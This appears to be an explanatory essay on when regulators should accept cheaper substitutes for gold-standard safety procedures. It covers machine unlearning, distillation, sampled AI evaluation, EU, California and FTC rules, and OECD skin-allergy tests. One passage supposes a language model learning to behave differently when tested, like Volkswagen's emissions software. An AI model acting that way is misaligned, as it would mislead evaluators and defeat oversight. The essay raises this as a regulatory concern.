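# When regulators should accept approximate safety procedures in place of costly gold standards

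## Reference procedures, cheaper substitutes and the three AI cases

Safety and privacy rules often require a company to prove something with a particular procedure, such as an animal study for a new chemical, a clinical trial for a medical device, or measurement with an approved type of monitor for city air. These procedures tend to be slow and expensive, so companies ask regulators to accept cheaper ones. Regulators of chemicals, devices and air pollution have answered such requests for decades, and AI developers now have strong reasons to make them too.

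In a hypothetical case, a hospital discovers that a developer trained a large language model on several thousand letters about its patients, and the patients demand erasure. The developer can easily delete the letters from its files, but the model has already learned from them. The only procedure certain to undo this is to train a new model from scratch without the letters, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer offers instead to adjust the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. The data protection authority must decide whether to accept this substitute.

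### The terms of the decision

A *reference procedure*, or gold standard, is the costly procedure that a rule names or that experts trust most. Here, it is training a new model. The developer's edit is a *substitute*, a cheaper, approximate procedure proposed in its place.

A school nurse who wants to keep feverish children out of class faces a small version of the same choice. The most trusted way to take a small child's temperature is with a rectal thermometer, but that is impractical for four hundred children at the school gate. A forehead scanner takes a second. Before relying on it, the nurse decides that she can accept a difference of up to 0.3 °C, then takes some children's temperatures both ways. That figure is her *margin*, the largest difference from the reference procedure that she will tolerate. She sets it first because, after seeing the readings, she could always choose a margin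 that the scanner met.

Suppose the scanner reads low on every child who has just come in from the cold. This is a *bias*, a consistent error in one direction. Measuring many children doesn't remove a bias, although it partly cancels out random errors. If she compared the two instruments only on ten-year-olds indoors, that is her *scope of acceptance*, the uses for which she has shown that the substitute works. She knows little about how well it works on toddlers or outdoors in January. Letting a feverish child into class is a *false acceptance*, which means passing something unsafe, and sending a healthy child home is a *false rejection*. A scanner that reads low will produce more false acceptances, which are the worse error for the classmates.

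### Equivalent results and equivalent protection

A substitute can be as good as the reference procedure in two ways. It gives an *equivalent result* if its answers nearly match the reference procedure's in each case. It gives *equivalent protection* if it keeps people at least as safe, even where the answers differ.

Suppose the nurse's scanner is erratic, off by as much as half a degree either way. That error exceeds her margin, so its results are not equivalent to the rectal thermometer's. But the scanner will still show at least 37.5 °C for any child whose true temperature is 38 °C or more, so she can catch all of those fevers by sending home everyone who reads 37.5 °C or more. Their classmates are as safe as they would be with the rectal thermometer, but she will also send home some healthy children.

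For the hospital's letters, an equivalent result would be an edited model that closely resembles the one retraining would have produced. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this. Equivalent protection would mean that patients are at least as safe from disclosure, and a filter that blocks every answer about them might achieve that without changing the model. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can push a leak score towards zero, while a model retrained without the data may still get some of the answers partly right. The filter could therefore score better than retraining on a test that only counts leaks, even though refusing every question makes the model behave less like a retrained one.

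Whether that should count as success depends on the complaint. A good filter may satisfy patients who fear exposure. It would not resolve the complaint in a case Yoon and colleagues describe, where a developer trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission. What the developer took is the general skill at mathematics that the model may have gained from the solutions, and blocking the original questions does not remove that skill.

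### How training stores information

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what it produces. These start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model a passage of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and check which token comes next. They then adjust the parameters very slightly to make that token more likely, and repeat this across trillions of tokens. Afterwards, the developer usually trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers.

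A hospital letter therefore has no entry of its own in the model. Training on it shifted a vast number of parameters by tiny amounts, and millions of other documents shifted the same ones. Subtracting the letter's shifts wouldn't remove its influence, because every later step of training began from parameters that the letter had already altered. IAPP's *Explaining model disgorgement* compares the problem to getting the butter back out of a baked cake. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude that a developer can treat the training data like a database and delete items from it, but only before training.

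The cake comparison is misleading in one respect, because models also memorise some passages almost exactly and can output them word for word when given the right prompt. A letter can therefore be reproduced in full even though it isn't stored in any one place in the model. In *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between academics and data protection regulators, Gray and Smith (2025) mention that Google DeepMind researchers extracted verbatim training text from a 2023 version of ChatGPT.

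Models also hold information that no single document contained. In Gray and Smith's example, one sentence in a dataset says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday, and another says that John's house is in Washington. Together they imply that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday. The experts at the meeting called such information latent, and called information that appears explicitly in the data observable. Retraining removes only observable information, because that is all someone can find and delete.

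The gold standard gives limited protection. Retraining a model without the deleted data removes that data's influence, but the model may still be able to produce something much like it. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. A user who enters that person's address and a few other facts may still get a correct guess about the person's health. The paper also gives a real example, an image generator called CommonCanvas that was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because he appears in people's personal photographs.

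Retraining also doesn't have one fixed outcome. Zach Izzo, a researcher on data deletion, observes in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum* (2021) that retraining a complicated model can produce a completely different one even if nobody has deleted any data. Because training involves chance, the results of a substitute procedure have to resemble a range of possible models.

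### What retraining costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip use by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of hours is the less reliable figure because it rests largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. Today's leading models probably cost more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training costs grow 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model trained a year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion.

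A developer that retrains a model does not have to repeat all the experiments behind the original. This saves substantial money, because final training runs took up less than half of the spending on computing for research and development at all three companies that Epoch AI compared. Even so, the cost of retraining is far out of proportion to a single erasure request.

Developers train new models with tens of billions of parameters or more all the time, but they can't retrain one for every removal request. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore goes too far when it calls retraining at that scale infeasible. Developers could collect requests and handle them together at the next scheduled retraining. The experts in Gray and Smith's summary discussed this option without much enthusiasm. Removing a lot of data at once may make the model worse at other things, and developers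 may come to update an existing model for years before they train a new one.

### The three AI cases

The hospital's case involves unlearning. The letters are the *forget set*, the training data whose influence the developer must remove. *Exact unlearning* produces a model from the same distribution as models trained without the forget set, normally by retraining all or part of the model. A developer that saved a copy just before adding the letters could restart from there. *Approximate unlearning*, which is cheaper, changes the trained model's parameters so that it resembles a model trained without the forget set. Individuals using the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), copyright owners, and businesses with contracts about their data demand removal, and the developer asks to meet their demands cheaply. Developers have often offered less than approximate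 unlearning. In July 2025, when Gray and Smith met, neither kind of unlearning was in routine use, and most developers relied on filters. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defends leaving the current model alone and excluding the person's data from all future training, though according to the article no enforcement case has tested this position.

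Distillation is relevant when the worry is about a dangerous ability rather than particular records. A government or a developer's own safety policy may call for a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen. The trusted way to get one is to filter the relevant material out of the training data and train from scratch. That requires a full training run and a search for the material, which can be difficult. Gray and Smith's experts thought a developer could build a classifier to find every passage of the first Harry Potter book, but doubted that anyone could do the same for every book. In the substitute procedure, the developer suppresses the dangerous ability in a model it already has, the *teacher*, and then trains a new model, the *student*, to imitate the teacher's outputs, hoping that the student picks up the useful abilities and not the suppressed one. Imitation can take much less computing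 than learning from raw text, because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word rather than just the word that appears in the text. The developer is again the one asking for the substitute to be accepted, since it wants credit for having removed the ability.

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model questions or tasks and scores what it does. The reference procedure would be to test every situation the model could meet, which is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of twenty words, and although most are nonsense, the rest are still far too many to test. Developers and auditors therefore use *sampled evaluation*, in which they test a selection of situations and infer the model's behaviour in the rest. A common example in safety research is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical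 and cyber-security risks, which researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in general. Both parties want a quicker procedure, because the developer wants to release its model and the auditor has limited time. Since nobody can carry out the reference procedure in full, a regulator can check a sample only against a larger sample, or against complete testing of some small, closed set of situations.

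### What older fields can lend

Chemicals, medical devices and air pollution are useful precedents because regulators in those fields had to write down their reasons for accepting substitutes. Chemical companies offer tests on cells in place of tests on animals. In the United States, device makers often avoid a new clinical trial by showing that their device is similar to a *predicate*, a device already on the market. Makers of air monitors offer instruments that are cheaper to run than the reference method. The resulting rules include numerical limits and have been in force long enough for people to discover some of the mistakes, while AI regulators don't yet have a comparable record.

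The comparison is limited because a solvent's chemistry stays the same after approval, while a model can be changed at any time by its developer or anyone else who has a copy of its parameters. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which information that a model had apparently lost came back after a little further training, or after quantization, a routine step that stores the parameters less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. A regulator's acceptance may therefore hold only for the exact version it examined.

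A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Air regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, because test questions often look different from ordinary use.

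### The order of the decision

A regulator can take the decision in six steps. The order matters, because a clear answer early on can make the later work pointless.

1. Find the legal standard. The rule may demand the reference procedure itself, an equivalent result, or equivalent protection. If the law requires the developer to take the letters' influence out of the model, no filter will do, however good. The law may also make its own allowance for cost. The Council of European Dentists, in CED (2026), reprints a proposed GDPR amendment under which companies must remove sensitive data, such as health records, that they find in AI models, with a separate provision for cases where removal takes disproportionate effort. The European Commission's main example of such effort is removal that would require re-engineering, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

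2. Check how good the reference procedure is. Retraining leaves latent information in place, and a substitute that imitates it perfectly will do the same.

3. Set the margin, and then compare. This is awkward for AI, because a developer that has to retrain its model to prove that the edit matches retraining has lost the whole saving. In practice the comparison will often have to use smaller models, and someone must then argue that the result carries over to the large one.

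4. Look at the evidence specific to the method. An edited model may give up the letters when a user rephrases the question, a student may inherit what its teacher was hiding, and a sample may miss a rare failure.

5. Weigh the cost saved against the harm of a false acceptance. The developer keeps the saving, while the harm falls mostly on patients or the public.

6. Attach conditions: a scope of acceptance, monitoring, and a way to withdraw. Acceptance can also be temporary. The researchers in Stanford HAI's article presented approximate deletion as a way to forget people quickly and postpone retraining to a cheaper moment, and a regulator could hold a developer to that by putting a date on it.

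## Finding the legal standard a substitute must meet

The regulator first has to work out whether the rule requires a procedure, a result or a level of protection. If it requires only a result, the company can choose any method that it can show works. The regulator also has to find out who, if anyone, may accept an alternative, because an official without that power can't approve even an excellent substitute.

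Legislators wrote some of the relevant law without AI models in mind. The GDPR's right to erasure, for example, dates from 2016 and doesn't mention them. The EU's AI Act covers AI models and has an explicit clause on alternatives.

### Alternative means under the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

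Article 55(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires providers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Only the duty to evaluate comes close to naming a procedure, and it doesn't specify which tests to run or require exhaustive testing. A developer that tests a sample of situations therefore isn't asking for an exception, and the regulator only has to decide whether the sample reflects the state of the art.

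A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European harmonised standard. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. That phrase appears in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), and it remains in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

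The Act doesn't define "adequate", and the European Commission expects the company to argue that its means are adequate. Commission guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. That makes the code something like a reference procedure, even though signing it is voluntary. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes a practical advantage of signing: the Commission then concentrates on checking whether the company keeps to the code. Companies that haven't signed should send the Commission a report on how they intend to comply. A company can also sign only part of the code. In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) listed xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security, so xAI had to show alternative means of complying on transparency and copyright.

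The Act's wording is stricter for "common specifications", which the Commission may write for general-purpose models and high-risk systems if no suitable harmonised standard arrives. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, a provider that departs from these specifications must justify that its technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". This is best read as requiring equivalent protection, so a provider may use a different method if it meets the legal requirements at least as well as the specifications do.

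"Adequate" is more open to dispute. A provider could claim that a cheap evaluation is adequate under Article 55 even though it is weaker than the one in the code, and the text doesn't rule this out. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice to draw on.

### Substitutes inside the Code of Practice

The existing code is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). On 1 August 2025 the Commission found it adequate for Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. However, according to the code's opening page, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

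Its safety and security chapter makes some room for cheaper methods. A recital, which explains the text but imposes no duty, supports recognising alternative means that are more efficient and achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". Under another recital, companies should use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk, which a sampled evaluation can rarely do. The security rules are more flexible. A company may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, but must explain how they do so in its report to the Commission's AI Office.

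The most developed provision concerns a "similarly safe or safer model". A company that has already assessed one model may do less work on another that resembles it. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, and it starts by choosing a "safe reference model". That model must meet three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable outcome and a report to the AI Office.
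2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to satisfy three more:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
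3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but the European Commission's Code sets no figure for the margin. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

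If a model qualifies, the company doesn't need to have it evaluated by independent outsiders before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates it would otherwise have to send the AI Office on its most capable models. It must still write the report and justify the comparison there, but nobody has to approve the comparison in advance.

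In effect, the Code accepts quick benchmarks in place of independent testing, so much depends on how well those benchmarks detect a dangerous difference. The Code is also generous in allowing an older model as the reference, since that model may never have had a full assessment under it. But a model that has used these exemptions doesn't appear to qualify as a reference for the next one, because it hasn't completed the full process. That should limit the drift that can build up when each product is compared with the one before, a known problem with medical devices.

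A student distilled from an approved teacher is an obvious candidate for this treatment, because it will often score no higher than the teacher. The developer would still have to consider whether the teacher's safeguards carried over. The provision doesn't help a developer that edits a model because the original was too dangerous to release, since that original can't be the safe reference model.

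### Unlearning as a way to comply with the AI Act

The Act never requires unlearning by name. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) lists six purposes for which a company might use it, including removing bias, countering poisoned training data and respecting copyright. The legal test varies with the purpose. A high-risk system, such as certain medical software, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the developer edits the model to remove the effect of mislabelled examples, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane would judge the edit mainly by the resulting accuracy. Finding only some of the bad examples might be enough, and the edited model wouldn't have to resemble a retrained one. These duties are not urgent, because the EU delayed the requirements for high-risk systems in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case,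 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

Marino and colleagues read the Act's rules on training data quality, by contrast, as applying to the dataset itself, so editing the model would not cure a breach. They leave open whether a company that repairs its dataset must also remove the bad data's influence from models it has already trained. If it must, unlearning could do this more cheaply than retraining. Almost the same question arises under data protection law.

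### What the GDPR requires a company to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. These include unlawful processing, withdrawn consent where the company has no other legal basis, and data that the company no longer needs. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article requires erasure but doesn't specify a procedure for it. The company decides how to respond, and a data protection authority or a court can overrule it.

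This right applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores none, so people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It regards a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must decide this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

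Under that test, if a developer edited the model until the hospital's letters were practically impossible to extract, and the model contained no other personal data, the developer could argue that nothing remained to erase. It would not have to show that the edited model resembled a retrained one. Austria's data protection authority set some precedent in 2018, when it accepted anonymisation as erasure in a case about ordinary customer records. A developer that relied on a filter would have a harder time making this argument, because anyone who obtained the model's parameters could still extract the letters.

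The opinion also covers models that a company developed with unlawfully processed data. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) lists possible measures ranging from a fine to erasing the whole dataset or the model itself. An authority that considers deleting a model should weigh whether this is proportionate, and may consider whether the company could retrain it instead. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists an order to retrain among the available measures. Velli (2024) notes the EDPB's reminder that people can also request erasure under Article 17 when a company has processed their data unlawfully.

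If a company anonymises a model after training it unlawfully, and the model's later use involves no personal data, the earlier breach shouldn't make that use unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The company can still face a penalty for the training. In the same opinion, the EDPB also suggests that companies let people report when a model reproduces their data, and then consider unlearning techniques in response. So the EDPB treats unlearning as a useful safeguard, but doesn't decide whether it satisfies Article 17.

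### Two readings of the duty to erase

On a lenient reading, a company complies if it makes a documented and proportionate response, such as deleting the person's records and excluding them from future training. The IAPP article mentioned earlier, Kota's *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, takes this position. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, argues that a company can guarantee this exclusion and auditors can check it, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough. One person's influence is also so diluted among billions of parameters that retraining would be unlikely to improve their privacy much.

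This argument holds only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show no memorisation or leakage of data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would reconsider a planned refresh of the model. The hospital's case fails the second, since many patients are asking at once, and may well fail the others. So even on the lenient reading, the developer couldn't simply promise to leave the letters out next time.

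On a strict reading, the model itself must no longer reflect the data. Article 17 gives this reading some support. It mentions the cost of implementation only where a company has made data public and must tell other companies about a request to erase it, and it doesn't qualify the basic duty to erase in this way. And if a model can reproduce a patient's letter, excluding the letter from the next model's training data leaves the model in use still able to reproduce it.

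Defenders of the lenient reading can reply that the GDPR balances data protection against other rights, in line with proportionality, and that the EDPB applies proportionality to orders to delete a model. But the EDPB passage is about how severe a regulator's measure should be. It doesn't follow that a company may ignore data left in its model just because removing them is expensive.

The strict reading seems stronger when someone can extract the data, and the lenient reading seems stronger when careful testing finds nothing to extract. A regulator that takes this view would spend less time on what "erase" means and more on how good the developer's extraction tests are.

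Enforcement has not settled which position is right. The lenient position is untested, as Kota acknowledges. The EDPB's opinion supports parts of the strict position, but it describes the authorities' powers and does not decide any company's case. The clearest enforcement against models themselves comes from the United States, under different law.

A GDPR amendment on sensitive data, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, might settle part of the question. When removing the data would take disproportionate effort, companies would instead have to protect them and keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, as ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. This would write a substitute into law, and a filter might satisfy it. It would apply only to sensitive data, though, and the need for a special provision could suggest that the present law is stricter.

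The proposal was still not law in June 2026, so an authority could not yet treat its softer standard as binding. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on the accompanying changes to the AI Act in May, but the two halves of the package had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

### California's right to deletion

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. This right may not cover much of the data used to train AI, because developers often get it from websites or other companies. For example, a developer that received medical letters from a hospital could argue that it had collected nothing from the patients.

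Where the right applies, it is clearer under this law than under the GDPR that models can be covered. Since January 2025, the law's definition of personal information has included the point that it can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The state's regulations, which treat backups separately, also allow a business to comply by erasing the information, deidentifying it, or aggregating it with other people's so that it no longer identifies anyone.

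A developer could reasonably argue from this wording that approximate unlearning is enough, since a model that can no longer output the information would fall outside the definition. The case for a filter is weaker, because a model whose filter users can evade is still "capable" of producing what the filter hides. The text doesn't specify how hard someone must try before the model counts as capable, so the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's attorney general or a court would have to decide.

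### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required a company to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had misled users of its photo-storage app about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users.

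A similar order followed in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms and other products developed from them. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, so its complaint was largely about how Rite Aid had used the technology.

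The Everalbum wording leaves almost no room for approximate unlearning, because it depends on how the company made the model. An edited model was still developed partly with the forbidden data, however little influence the data still have. Retraining from scratch on other data would be allowed, and so would restarting from a copy saved before the company trained on the forbidden data. It is less clear whether distillation would be allowed. The student model is never trained on the original data, but it is trained on the outputs of a teacher model that was, and the FTC could reasonably regard that as using the data indirectly.

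The purpose of these orders supports a strict interpretation. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A company that keeps an edited model keeps most of what it gained, even if the edit fully protects the people in the data. Equivalent protection is therefore the wrong standard for an order meant to take away a gain.

The orders are limited precedents. All three were settlements, so no court had to decide whether deletion was justified over the company's objection. They bind only the companies named in them, and none involved a model as costly to replace as a large language model. The FTC could write future orders differently, for example by allowing unlearning with independent verification. A company already under an order has to ask the FTC, or the court that issued the order, to change it if the company wants to use a substitute.

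### The rules compared

| Rule | What it demands | Who may accept a substitute | What happens when the text is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Mainly documentation and protection from systemic risk, with state-of-the-art evaluation but no named test | The European Commission | "Adequate" has no definition, so the provider must argue its case, probably by comparison with the Code |
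| AI Act, Article 41, if the Commission adopts common specifications | Compliance at least equivalent to what the specifications would achieve | The authority enforcing the Act, which for general-purpose models is the Commission | The provider must justify its own solution |
| Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" models | No material increase in risk over a safe reference model | The company decides first and justifies the comparison to the AI Office | The company chooses its own safety margin and must defend it |
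| GDPR, Article 17 | Erasure of personal data | The company decides first, and a data protection authority or court can overrule it | The article doesn't mention models, so both readings remain arguable |
| Proposed GDPR amendment on sensitive data in AI | Removal, or protection where removal takes disproportionate effort | The company would decide first, subject to the same authorities | The existing GDPR applies until the proposal becomes law |
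| California Consumer Privacy Act | Deletion, deidentification or aggregation | The company decides first, subject to the state privacy agency, the attorney general and the courts | Whether a filtered model is still "capable" of output is open |
| FTC model-deletion orders | Deletion of models made with the specified data | The FTC or the issuing court, by changing the order | The order covers only the named company, and the FTC must bring a new case against anyone else |

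## Checking how good the reference procedure is

When a rule requires an equivalent result, the regulator compares the substitute with the reference procedure and counts every difference against the substitute. This is fair only if the reference procedure gives the right answer. If it is often wrong, a more accurate substitute may fail the comparison, while one that makes the same mistakes will pass.

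Chemical regulators ran into this problem when they looked for ways to replace animal tests. Many of their tests follow guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of 38 countries. Members are bound to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and good laboratory practice. Kovatch (2024), the US coordinator for these guidelines, sums up the policy in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* as "Tested once, accepted everywhere". This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, but a flaw in one guideline can affect decisions in dozens of countries.

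### The mouse test for skin allergy

Some chemicals in cosmetics, glues and cleaning products can cause a skin allergy. The first contact may have no visible effect, but it primes the immune system, and later contacts bring on an itchy rash. Toxicologists call such a chemical a skin sensitiser.

The standard animal test for sensitisers is the local lymph node assay, or LLNA. A technician applies the chemical to both ears of several mice and then measures how much the immune cells multiply in the lymph nodes that drain the ears. The technician measures this with a radioactive ingredient of DNA, which dividing cells take up. The chemical counts as a sensitiser if the cells multiply at least three times as much as in mice that received only the solvent.

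The LLNA is fairly consistent. An OECD expert group found that repeat studies of a chemical usually led to the same classification once the group had excluded poor-quality studies, although few chemicals had enough repeats for a firm conclusion. But a consistent test can still be inaccurate, because if mice react to a chemical that doesn't cause allergies in people, repeat studies will usually give the same wrong answer.

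### Three laboratory tests and a majority vote

A chemical has to pass through several steps to cause an allergy, and no single laboratory test covers them all. Casati, Asturiol and colleagues (2022), in *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*, describe three tests that each cover one step:

- **DPRA.** A sensitiser usually has to attach to proteins in the skin. The laboratory mixes the chemical with two short synthetic protein fragments and measures how much of them it uses up. An average loss above 6.38% counts as positive.
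- **KeratinoSens.** Skin cells respond to a sensitiser by switching on protective genes. The laboratory uses modified cells that also make a light-producing enzyme when this happens. The result is positive if the enzyme's activity rises more than 1.5-fold while over 70% of the cells survive.
- **h-CLAT.** Certain immune cells carry the alarm to the lymph nodes. The laboratory exposes similar human cells to the chemical and looks for a rise in two molecules on their surface.

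Under the two-out-of-three rule, the laboratory runs any two of these tests. If they agree, it accepts their result. If they disagree, it runs the third test and accepts the majority result. The OECD adopted the rule in 2021 as part of Guideline 497, along with two approaches that convert the DPRA, the h-CLAT and a computer prediction into a score. All three approaches are fixed procedures, so two laboratories with the same data will reach the same conclusion.

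A result just above a cut-off might fall just below it if the laboratory repeated the test. The OECD's experts therefore calculated a borderline range for each test. For KeratinoSens, which has a cut-off of 1.5, the range is 1.35 to 1.67. By default, the two-out-of-three rule gives a conclusive answer only if two tests agree and both results lie outside their borderline ranges. Otherwise the answer is inconclusive, and the company must provide other evidence. This happened with 34 (20%) of the 168 chemicals the OECD used to check the rule.

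### Comparing both methods with human data

The OECD's experts could check both the two-out-of-three rule and the mouse test against results from older studies in which researchers applied chemicals to volunteers' skin. If they had compared the rule only with the mouse test, it would have looked unsafe, because it missed about a quarter of the chemicals that the mouse test identified as sensitisers.

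The table uses figures from OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (July 2026). Casati and colleagues had already reported the main finding, the mouse test's score, in 2022. *Sensitivity* is the share of sensitisers that a test catches, and *specificity* is the share of harmless chemicals that it clears. The numbers of chemicals were calculated from the published rates.

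| Method, compared with human data | Sensitisers caught (sensitivity) | Harmless chemicals cleared (specificity) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test, 56 chemicals | 44 of 47 (0.94) | 2 of 9 (0.22) | 0.58 |
| Two-out-of-three rule, all 65 chemicals | 45 of 54 (0.83) | 9 of 11 (0.82) | 0.83 |
| Two-out-of-three rule, 55 conclusive results | 42 of 47 (0.89) | 7 of 8 (0.88) | 0.88 |
| Score with computer prediction (first version), all 65 chemicals | 50 of 54 (0.93) | 6 of 11 (0.55) | 0.74 |

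*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The mouse test has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.22, so its balanced accuracy is 0.58. Calling every chemical a sensitiser would score 0.5, and so would tossing a coin.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would have hidden the problem. The mouse test was right about 46 of 56 chemicals (82%), and the two-out-of-three rule about 54 of 65 (83%). The scores are close because most of the chemicals were sensitisers, which the mouse test is good at catching. A procedure that called all 56 chemicals sensitisers would have been right about 84% of them.

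OECD's *Guideline No. 497* concludes that its approaches are at least as informative as the mouse test. This is clearly true on balanced accuracy, but that measure weights both kinds of error equally, and a regulator may not. Missing a sensitiser is a false acceptance. The two-out-of-three rule missed 9 of 54 sensitisers, and 5 of 47 even among its conclusive results, while the mouse test missed 3 of 47. The approach that adds a computer prediction missed only 4 of 54 and still cleared more harmless chemicals than the mouse test did. A regulator that wants equivalent protection therefore has better evidence for that approach than for the two-out-of-three rule, despite its lower balanced accuracy. The sets of chemicals differ slightly, so small differences between the methods mean little.

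Excluding inconclusive results raises the two-out-of-three rule's balanced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.88. Leaving them out is reasonable if companies do bring further evidence on those chemicals. But a company that quotes the higher figure should also mention that the rule gives no firm answer for about one chemical in five.

### Whose mistake is it?

The human data also changed how the experts understood one apparent weakness of the laboratory tests. The United Kingdom and Denmark had found that, among chemicals that dissolve readily in fat, the tests missed more of those that the mouse test classed as sensitisers, with sensitivity 17–29% lower. Most of the chemicals that the cell tests missed had still poisoned the cells, so they must have reached them, despite a suspicion that fat-soluble chemicals didn't dissolve well enough in the watery test fluids to do so.

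When the mouse test was compared with the volunteer studies, most of its false alarms involved fat-soluble chemicals, so some of the laboratory tests' supposed misses may have been correct results. The evidence is thin, because only 12 fat-soluble chemicals had a human classification.

Computer predictions seemed to do better on these chemicals, losing only 1–5% of their sensitivity. But the OECD points out that their developers had trained them on results from the mouse test and an older guinea pig test. Some of their agreement with the mouse test therefore comes from this training, including agreement on results the mouse test gets wrong.

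### Too few harmless chemicals

The mouse test's specificity of 0.22 is based on nine harmless chemicals, of which it cleared two. Clearing one more would have raised its balanced accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.63. A standard 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 3% to 60%. The two-out-of-three rule cleared nine of eleven harmless chemicals, which gives an interval from about 48% to 98%. The rule is probably much better than the mouse test at clearing harmless chemicals, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

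This shortage came about even though the experts collected 2,277 results from volunteer studies going back to the late 1950s. Most of the studies tested only one dose, often too high or too low to classify the chemical, and about 73% of the usable results didn't support even a yes-or-no answer. By combining studies, the experts managed to classify 66 chemicals, of which 11 were harmless.

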